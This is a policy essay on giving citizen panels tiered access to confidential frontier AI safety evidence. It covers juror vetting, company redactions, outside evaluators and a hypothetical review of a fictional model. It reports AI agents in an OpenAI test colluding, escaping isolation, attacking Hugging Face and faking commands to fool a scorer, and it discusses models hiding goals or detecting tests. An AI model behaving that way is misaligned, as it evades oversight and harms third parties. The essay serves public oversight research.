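Citizen panels can correct their membership in ways that juries cannot. In the *Ford* case, the Court of Appeal held that an English trial judge was right not to order a multiracial jury, because judges should not interfere with random selection. Panel organisers routinely balance members by age, sex and region. They could also reserve five of the 24 seats for people with close family abroad and keep inviting such people until five had passed vetting.

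This works for traits that the organisers know about and can count, but not for a group none of whose members can join the panel. If the rules exclude all non-citizens, their *r* is zero, and sending more invitations will not help.

An imbalance in attitudes is harder to correct, and for a panel on secret government evidence it may matter most. Suppose that half the public distrusts the security agencies, and that 35 percent of these people would agree to be vetted, against 70 percent of the rest. If the two halves are otherwise alike, a panel of 24 would have about eight distrustful members instead of twelve. Vetting would reduce the chance of a distrustful majority from 42 percent to about 3 percent. This would be hard to notice from a list of members, because the panel could still match the public in sex, age and region.

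Organisers could ask about trust on the reply form and reserve half the seats for people who say they have little. Climate Assembly UK did something similar in 2020 when it balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change. This would restore the number of distrustful members, but the panel would probably still lack the most distrustful people, because they are more likely to refuse to let officials go through their records.

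### Vetting a panel with less distortion

One compromise is to vet people only after the lottery has picked them. Strömberg and Degerfeldt recommend something like this for the heads of Swedish courts. Because an investigation intrudes on people's privacy, the appointing board would vet its first choice and move on to the next candidate only if that person failed. For a citizen panel, this would mean investigating perhaps thirty people instead of several hundred. Each replacement would have to pass the same test, so the formula gives the same shares and the panel would be no more representative. But organisers could replace anyone who refused or failed with someone of similar age and background, and could publish the number of refusals and failures at each stage.

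Narrower grounds for exclusion would do more to protect the panel's make-up. The English rules combine two concerns, that a juror might misuse secret evidence and that a juror might hold extreme views. The risk of misuse is a reason to vet a panel that will read secrets. But vetting for extreme views is dangerous for a panel on AI, because an official could decide that someone who campaigns to stop AI development holds the "extreme views" of a "pressure group". Strong opinions are also less of a threat to a panel than to a jury, because a panel has facilitators, usually only gives advice, and can record a minority's disagreement in its report.

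People who fail could also be told why. Before the 1980 guidelines, the prosecution made a well-known chartered accountant stand by in a trial of anarchists and gave no reason. He attracted a good deal of criticism. Havers later explained to Parliament that a document found with a defendant named both the accountant and Lord Mountbatten, and might have been a list of targets. A police officer had recognised the accountant's name. The prosecution couldn't say so at the time without risking the trial, but it could probably have told the accountant's side of the story to the judge in private. In Sweden, people can normally comment on what the registers say about them before the information goes to whoever is vetting them, unless secrecy prevents it. That would at least catch cases in which officials have confused two people with the same name.

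The last question is who decides. In the 1980 debate the MP Clement Freud suggested involving an independent judge when the defence wanted information about jurors. Havers preferred to rely on the DPP. Sweden has moved further from ministerial control, at least for its judges. Strömberg and Degerfeldt proposed transferring the vetting of court heads from the government to the Judges Board, which nominates judges. Five of the board's nine members are current or former judges, and parliament chooses two others to represent the public.

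Their strongest example was the Defence Intelligence Court, which decides whether Swedish agencies may intercept communications. The defence ministry vetted the court's head and was also responsible for the success of the agencies that appeared before the court.

The government accepted the general idea in *Säkerhetsprövning av domare och några andra frågor som rör Domarnämnden* (Regeringen, 2020), but the proposal's list of courts whose heads the board would vet omits the Defence Intelligence Court. The government told the board to prepare to take over security vetting in April 2021 if parliament agreed (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Domarnämnden att förbereda övertagandet av ansvaret för säkerhetsprövning*, 2020). Nacka tingsrätt, a district court, doubted that the board was suited to vetting people for the most sensitive posts and thought the Security Police, or perhaps the armed forces, should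 do it.

The objection is fair, because judges are not experts on how foreign spies recruit people. Strömberg and Degerfeldt had already suggested that the board could call in specialists from both services and still make the decision itself. For a citizen panel, security officials could likewise present what they have found about a member, and a judge could decide whether it justifies removal.

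## Frontier AI safety evidence and who sees it now

A citizen panel would learn far more from a frontier AI model's evaluations and safety case than from its weights, and much of that material would do less harm than the weights if it leaked.

### Model weights

A large model's weights can run to hundreds of billions of numbers. A panel member who opened the file might see 0.0173, −0.2041 and 0.0068, but couldn't tell whether those numbers help the model write a poem or break into a bank. Engineers can't tell from the numbers either. They learn what the model can do by running it, or by using other software to look for patterns inside it as it runs. The useful evidence is therefore what testers found and how they explain it.

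Stolen weights are dangerous because a thief can run the model where the developer can't monitor it or recall it, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer Anthropic, includes recommendations for the whole industry. One is that once AI can do the work of a company's entire research staff, the company should have controls strong enough to stop even its chief executive from getting round the rules on using the model. By that standard, no panel member should have a copy of the weights.

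A panel might still ask how well a developer guards its weights. Anthropic (2026) lists controls it was planning in 2024, such as planting fake weights to catch intruders and giving staff only temporary access, which they would have to justify and someone else would have to approve. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for weights. The security company Irregular says the top two are meant to defend against highly capable attackers, including states. A panel would learn far more from an audit against those levels than from the weights, and a leaked audit would help a thief only until the developer fixed the weaknesses it described.

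### Evaluations

An evaluation file shows the tasks testers set, what the model did and how they scored it. A reviewer also needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to do each task, because a model that fails at first may succeed with better tools or instructions.

Even a simple result can mislead. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff it surveyed believed its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. A lay person can easily see why that matters, but would have no reason to ask about it after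 reading only "0 of 16".

The cost of a leak depends on which part of the file gets out.

| What leaks | Who could use it | Can the developer undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a weapon that a model wrote during a test | Anyone able to follow them | No |
| A way round the model's safeguards | Anyone who can use the model | Often, by changing the safeguards |
| Test questions and answers | Developers whose models might learn them, which would spoil the test | Mostly, by writing new tests |
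| The fact that a model failed a test | Journalists, customers and regulators | No, but the public may benefit |

A panel could do much of its work knowing only that a failure occurred, which is the least dangerous of these. It would need more detail if the developer claimed that the test was unrealistic or that the failure was harmless.

### Safety cases

Anthropic's risk reports are close to being safety cases. The one METR reviewed argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage, meaning harmful actions it takes on its own. It considers eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding weaknesses in code or escaping the company's control. Part of its argument is that Anthropic's tests found no dangerous hidden goals and that the model is very unlikely to be able to conceal such goals from them.

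A lay reader can follow this reasoning and see where it might fail. If the model could conceal its goals, a clean test result would be weak evidence of safety. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about the concealment claim, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

The main obstacle for a panel would be length, since Anthropic's August 2026 report has 186 pages. The full version of such a report may also describe how the company trains and monitors its models. If it leaked, the company could change its monitoring, but competitors would still know its training methods.

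### Who sees more than the public

Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages redacted. Its policy allows redactions to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, and doesn't rule out other reasons. The company acknowledges each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the full final report, so a panel of 24 would increase the number of readers by at most 12%.

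*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Outside reviewers can check some of these claims, on terms that vary widely.

| Reviewer | What they could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, early 2026 | The full report and answers to questions | Only what Anthropic approved |
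| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Records of one incident, and staff who knew about it | Their findings, after OpenAI had redacted any non-public information it chose |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR staff working inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Their findings, except for narrow categories of secret |

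No government agency has to clear these reviewers. METR (2026) describes its own rules for handling secrets. It checks the background and references of people it hires, and trains them with mock questioning. Staff refer to an unreleased model by a code name such as "playful-panda", even when both people know which model it is. The rules also warn that if someone says METR has no access to one company's new model, a listener may work out whose model it does have. A panel member without this training could easily make that mistake while trying to be discreet.

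Reviewers' computers are also a risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at its expense, and that in May others tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses.

### Checking Anthropic's redactions

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, when it received drafts with and without the redactions (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). For the Opus 4.6 report it asked four things about the redactions:

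- what kind of information they covered;
- whether the stated reasons were right;
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety redaction also protected the company's own security. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm. None had much influence on METR's conclusions.

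This is reassuring about the text that Anthropic blacked out, but less so about what Anthropic never put in the report, which readers can't detect from the redactions. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed its assessment. It learned, for example, that an automated check for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4 percent of the training environments, though a basic human review had found nothing worse there. METR did not assess whether the report should have included such answers.

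Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. The company could have vetoed the whole review but did not. Two months later, METR published a less favourable review. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

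### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation.

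The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine. The investigators could not ask how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR had just set out what a thorough investigation would need, including the ability to run every model involved and search the training data.

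The investigators got more data by asking for it. They started with about 285 transcripts. After they reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set of 1,196. Most contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the investigators relied on AI to analyse them and warned that it made mistakes. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. The investigators thought they would have noticed extensive faking, but could not rule it out.

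OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, so they paraphrased others. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers have to trust that statement, much as jurors trust a judge who has approved a summary. But a judge can reject a summary, whereas the investigators had to negotiate with OpenAI over how to describe what it removed.

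### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. Behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack arises before the model is finished, and some risks depend on how well a company monitors its own use of AI. Apollo evaluates models for a living and wants this work, but the attack supports its argument.

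Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

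Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' design from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. The six have signed binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

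On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes that accord as a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

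Reviewers with limited access can still find problems. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported that they had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities (METR).

### What governments can demand

A law can give governments more access than invited reviewers get. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can require documents from developers of general-purpose models, ask for access to a model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets, so they could not simply hand a file to a citizen panel. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

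California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer decides what to redact to protect, for example, trade secrets or public safety. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to compare the published version with the full text.

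Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested Anthropic's models, but developers give it access voluntarily. In the United States, the June 2026 order provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, so the executive branch would decide who could read the results.

### How far this resembles secret evidence in court

Frontier AI review most resembles court practice in how reviewers handle secrets. Much like outside lawyers under a protective order, METR's staff at Anthropic promise secrecy, use the other side's equipment and can't share everything they learn with the people who rely on them. METR's check of the five redactions also resembles a judge's comparison of a CIPA summary with the original. Companies give reasons for secrecy that courts already know how to weigh, such as protecting trade secrets and public safety.

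Unlike a judge, METR can't order the company or the government to do anything. If it thinks a redaction is wrong, it can complain, but the passage stays hidden. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a model can automate AI research to a high degree and the public report omits information important to judging the risk. The company's leaders, or the trust that helps oversee it, decide whether both conditions are met. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers.

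The developer also has a stake in the decision its evidence informs. Prosecutors similarly hold the secrets and want a conviction, but they have to persuade a court. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior officer normally decide whether the company's own assessment is good enough to go ahead. A citizen panel that only gave advice would leave that decision with them.

Jurors usually decide what someone has already done, whereas a panel would have to judge what a model might do after millions of people start using it. The best evidence may come too late for the panel to use. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and a panel that reported before release would not have had that evidence.

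The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months. By the time METR finished reviewing one section of the August 2026 report on 5 November, it had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Adjourning a trial for months doesn't change what the defendant did, but a panel that waited that long for a file might judge a model the company had already replaced.

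Finally, no one in the defendant's position can force the developer to choose between disclosing evidence and losing its case, so reviewers depend on the company's goodwill. A judge can rule against the government without worrying that she will lose access to evidence in later cases. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, however, admitted that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

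## Designs for showing AI safety evidence to a citizen panel in tiers

People who want randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI have written much more about how to choose them than about what they may read. Their proposals offer little guidance on what a panel should do when a developer blacks out part of a risk report.

### Published proposals and secret evidence

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected people, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would pick three model constitutions, which are documents setting out the values and rules that a developer trains its model to follow. Developers would not have to adopt any of the three, but only those that did could win certain federal contracts.

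The council could probably do most of this with public documents. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would test how models trained on each constitution perform, and some results could be confidential. Frazier proposes no rule for handling those. CAISI would also help compile and vet the members' training materials, so if it held back a bad result, the members might have no other way to learn of it.

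The proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA) would bring together 1,170 people, six drawn by lot from each of 195 countries, for two weeks to write rules for AI companies. This assembly would also confirm a committee of 25 experts to enforce the rules. Companies would have to prove that they comply, perhaps through filings that "may be audited by the general public". Public filings could work for a privacy policy, but a company that had to prove its model couldn't help with cyberattacks would have to either publish the attacks it had tested or leave them out.

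In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that is independent of the leading AI companies and national governments. Independence would help members resist pressure, but companies and governments hold the evidence. An assembly that no government had set up could hardly meet the need-to-know condition for reading classified files.

Some citizen panels have already discussed questions about AI that don't require secret evidence. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India considered how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. They received balanced briefings and questioned experts, according to Stanford, whose researchers developed the online platform. In Switzerland, 40 people spent four days writing 20 proposals on AI, according to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. No well-known citizen panel has read confidential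 AI evaluations or national-security files, although one may have done so privately.

### An illustrative panel and its question

The court and security precedents can be combined into a procedure with three tiers of access. The version below is an untested illustration, and Larch, the developer in it, is imaginary.

In one design, a statute creates a panel of 24 people, chosen by lottery, and asks them whether a particular model release meets a risk limit. A larger assembly has already set that limit in public. Separating the two decisions makes it harder for a developer to argue, once it has a finished model to sell, that the limit was too strict all along.

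Suppose the limit is that a released model must not make it much easier for people without professional training to break into a hospital's computer network. Panel members must still decide what counts as "much easier" and how sure they need to be.

The question also has to specify how the model will be released. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case covers only a given way of deploying a model, and a developer may publish the weights or offer the model only through an online service. If Larch published the weights, users could remove the safeguards, so tests of those safeguards would prove very little. Larch wants to offer an online service, where it can keep the safeguards in place and update them.

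Finally, the statute has to settle what happens if the panel says no. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts two proposals from developers. An outside evaluator could not block a release under OpenAI's proposal, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. In the illustration, Larch cannot release the model without the panel's approval.

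| Tier | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public summary | Anyone | The developer's argument, the tests that bear on the limit, and any known failures |
| 2. Supervised reading room | The 24 panel members | Test reports, reviewers' criticisms and relevant trade secrets, without details that would help someone cause serious harm |
| 3. Expert access | Two cleared neutral experts, and the officials who check the summaries | The whole file, including working attack methods and classified findings, and the model itself |

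Organisers check panel members' identities and ask about conflicts of interest, such as shares in an AI company, but do not require a security clearance. The reading room follows much the same rules as a source-code inspection, except that members can lock their notes in a safe between sessions and discuss the files with one another in private.

### Who sorts the evidence and checks the summaries

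Larch proposes a tier for each passage and gives a reason. Anthropic has suggested a similar rule for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, but would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. A developer with the final say would be tempted to redact too much, so in this design a judge decides the tier of each passage.

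The judge puts a passage in the third tier only if someone could use it, or repeat it from memory, to cause serious harm. Value to competitors is enough reason to keep a passage out of the public summary but not out of the reading room.

Classified passages are an exception. The judge cannot declassify them, so in the illustration they stay in the third tier even if they seem harmless. The Data Protection Review Court, which reviews complaints from people abroad about American surveillance, has the same restriction. Its judges and special advocates must hold clearances but cannot declassify anything or give anyone else access to classified information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information security and classified national security information*.

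The panel's advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance and technical training, looks for reasons the release might not meet the limit. The advocate fills the role that the defendant has in a criminal trial.

The judge and the advocate compare every summary with its original to check that it gives the panel substantially the same ability to decide whether the release meets the limit, a test adapted from CIPA. The advocate lists each fact in the original that could change a careful reader's answer, and the judge checks that the summary includes it, at least in general terms. If a fact is too dangerous to include even in general terms, the judge tells the panel which question it affects, and members can ask the experts that question.

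Larch must supply an index of every relevant test it ran, including those it abandoned or repeated, because comparing documents will not reveal a test that Larch left out of the file. A senior officer signs the index and faces a penalty for knowingly signing a false one. The experts check the index against the company's computer logs.

### One test result in all three tiers

Larch's testers build a copy of a hospital network and tell the model to break into it. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts with its safeguards off and refuses all 40 times with them on. An outside tester then finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, and the model succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts. After Larch changes the safeguards, the tester tries the same wording 20 more times without success.

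For the public summary, Larch writes that the current version "did not complete any attack with its safeguards on". This is true, but the advocate objects that it leaves out the earlier failure, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the safeguards. The judge makes Larch add that a tester got round the safeguards on an earlier version and that the same method failed against the current one. This tells the public about the earlier failure without revealing how to reproduce it.

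In the reading room, panel members see the number of attempts, the tester's report and an outline of how the new safeguards work. The judge has blacked out the form of words. One member, a bus driver, notices that the tester tried only the old words on the new version. Twenty failures are also weaker evidence than they look. If the old words still worked one time in seven, there would be about a 5 percent chance of 20 failures in a row. The panel sends the experts three questions:

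- Can different words get past the new safeguards?
- How long would someone without training take to find them?
- Could that person then complete the attack?

The experts spend a week with the model and try ten new wordings 20 times each. One wording works 6 times, and the other nine never work. The experts reply that the safeguards can still fail, that two specialists took four days to find the wording, and that an untrained person who had it could probably complete the attack. They disagree about the second question. One thinks untrained people would almost never find the wording on their own. The other expects somebody to post it online within weeks. Before the panel receives these answers, the judge and the advocate compare them with the experts' notes.

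The members still do not know the words, but they don't need to know them to decide how much weight to give the risk that someone will share them. Experience of how people behave may be as useful for that decision as technical skill. They vote 17 to 7 that the release does not meet the limit. Larch can fix the fault and apply again.

If a panel member now told a friend what the experts had found, it would probably do little harm, because nobody outside Larch can use the model yet. It could do more harm if one of Larch's older models, already on sale, had the same weakness, so the judge would have to ask about older models before sending the answers to the panel.

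### Choosing the experts

The panel depends heavily on the experts' answers, so it matters who chooses the experts. EPFL reports that 57 percent of survey respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 42 percent for the Swiss authorities and 10 percent for technology companies. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails. Both surveys suggest that a panel would be more likely to believe a university scientist than someone paid by a developer, though neither covered experts who read secret files.

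Universities cannot supply everything a panel might need. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. OpenAI has an interest in who regulates it, but the point about classified intelligence is hard to dispute.

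The illustration therefore uses a standing pool of experts from universities, nonprofits and government laboratories, whom the government has cleared before any case begins. Panel members interview several and choose two, at most one of whom may work for the government. Larch can object to an expert who has a specific conflict of interest, such as a job with a competitor, but not because the expert is good at bypassing safeguards.

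### When a developer or an agency refuses

If Larch withholds a file or won't let the experts run the model, the panel must assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable. If Larch needed that evidence to show that it meets the limit, the release fails. Larch can then keep the evidence secret only by giving up the release, a choice similar to the one prosecutors face under CIPA.

This rule would be unfair if an agency withheld a classified finding, because Larch could not hand it over. The judge therefore needs the power to order the agency to show the finding to the cleared experts. This power is the least dependable part of the design, because governments would probably resist it and US courts rarely interfere with decisions about who may see classified material. A weaker rule would stop the agency from buying or using the model until it cooperated, but this wouldn't affect an agency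 that didn't want the model.

The rule about missing evidence also depends on the panel's power to block a release. If the panel could only advise, it could publish a list of what Larch had refused to show, but Larch could still release the model.

### What members sign and what they can say

Organisers send the secrecy agreement with the invitation, so that people who object to it can decline before the final draw. If members first saw the agreement on the opening morning, more of them might drop out. Panel members already often drop out on or around the first day, which can leave a panel too small or unrepresentative, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025). Organisers have to choose any alternates before they know who will leave.

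Members promise not to repeat anything from the reading room that the judge has not published, to leave their notes there, and to report anyone who tries to get information from them. The promise lasts three years, unless the judge extends it for a particular passage. Deliberately revealing something that could cause serious harm is a crime. If a member reveals a trade secret that isn't dangerous, the developer can sue.

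The agreement also explicitly allows members to say how they voted and explain why, using anything in the published record. If they suspect wrongdoing, they may take secret evidence of it to the judge or to a named committee of the legislature.

Within 30 days of the vote, the panel publishes its decision, its reasons and any dissent. The public summary and the experts' answers come out at the same time. The judge removes only details that are dangerous, classified or commercially secret, and states how many passages remain secret and on what grounds. In Larch's case, people would learn that the safeguards could still fail and that the experts disagreed about how much this mattered.

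The deadline is there to make a leak like the one at Rocky Flats less likely.

### The size of the panel and the voting rule

The theory behind *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) is that a panel's decision should come close to what the whole population would decide if everyone could deliberate. A panel of 24 will sometimes miss by chance. Suppose 60 percent of the public would reject Larch's release after hearing the evidence. If the panel were a simple random sample and members voted independently, the chances would be:

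| Outcome | Panel of 24 | Panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority against release | 79% | 97% |
| Tie | 10% | 1% |
| Majority for release | 11% | 2% |

A panel of 100 is much more reliable, but it puts four times as many people in the reading room. Another option is to keep the panel at 24 and require 16 votes to approve a release. The panel would then have a less than 1 percent chance of approving a release that 60 percent of the public would reject. However, it would also approve only about a third of the releases that 60 percent of the public would accept.

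Real members influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide. The illustration uses the 16-vote rule because a developer can fix a fault and apply again, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. Someone who thought delaying a useful model was just as serious would prefer a simple majority.

### Three rival designs

The three-tier design needs a judge, an advocate and cleared experts, and if they are careless, the panel may never find out. Sorting the file, holding the meetings and waiting for the experts could easily take two months. Each of the main alternatives would avoid some of these problems.

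| Design | Failure it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three tiers | A leak of dangerous details, or a summary that misleads the panel | It is slow and relies on a few officials and experts |
| Full access on oath | Someone hiding or softening evidence before the panel sees it | Every member could repeat a dangerous method |
| Vetted standing pool | Untrustworthy members, and long waits for clearance | The panel is less representative and may grow close to those it oversees |
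| No secret evidence | Any leak through the panel | Citizens cannot check how someone else applies their limit |

Panel members given full access on oath would read all the evidence, as American jurors read classified exhibits. The advantage is that they wouldn't have to rely on anyone else to screen or summarize it. A judge who knew little about AI might have accepted Larch's first summary, and the panel might then never have asked about the safeguards. Members with the whole file could have found the earlier failure themselves.

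They might not have found it, because the whole file could be too long to read and they would still need someone to tell them where to look. Knowing the exact words that got past Larch's safeguards also wouldn't help them judge its release. Unlike jurors in an espionage trial, they would not be deciding how sensitive a document is. Full access is easier to defend for evidence that is only embarrassing or commercially valuable, and the reading room already gives members that access.

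The government could instead create a standing pool by clearing a few hundred randomly chosen people in advance, then draw each panel from it. This would spare each new panel the long wait for clearance. Members could read classified findings themselves, and if they served for two years, as Frazier proposes for his council, they could also compare evidence from different developers.

The objection to a standing pool is that it would gradually become less like the public. The AIRA proposal argues that short terms give companies less time to build relationships with members and pressure them. Vetting would also leave the pool short of people who distrust the security agencies. A standing pool is most useful for reviewing the government's own classified tests, because unvetted citizens may not be able to see them at all. But those tests are also where the public would have most reason to worry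 about a panel with too few sceptics.

The third alternative avoids secret evidence altogether by having citizens only set the risk limit. One Project's *How to Make AI* favours this division of work, with citizens deciding "what risks are unacceptable" and experts putting their decisions into practice. How much risk to accept is a question of values that an assembly can spend months on, whereas working out why a model failed a test takes specialists and often has to happen quickly. Citizens could also agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and meet again afterwards to judge whether officials had kept to it. Nobody would have to sign a secrecy agreement, the assembly could be much larger than 24, and outsiders could read everything its members had read.

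But someone still has to apply the limit. In Larch's case, that means deciding whether a weakness that two specialists took four days to find makes an attack "much easier" for ordinary people. If Larch decides, it will be tempted to interpret the limit loosely. If a regulator decides in private, the citizens who set the limit can't tell whether the regulator applied it or replaced it with a looser one. A later review would help only if the reviewers could see the evidence, which brings back the problem of secrecy.

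Many releases will probably not raise such a close question. For those, it may be enough for citizens to set a limit in public and for a regulator to publish the reasons for its decisions. A government could reserve the three-tier procedure for cases in which an outside evaluator disputes the developer's claim to have met the limit.
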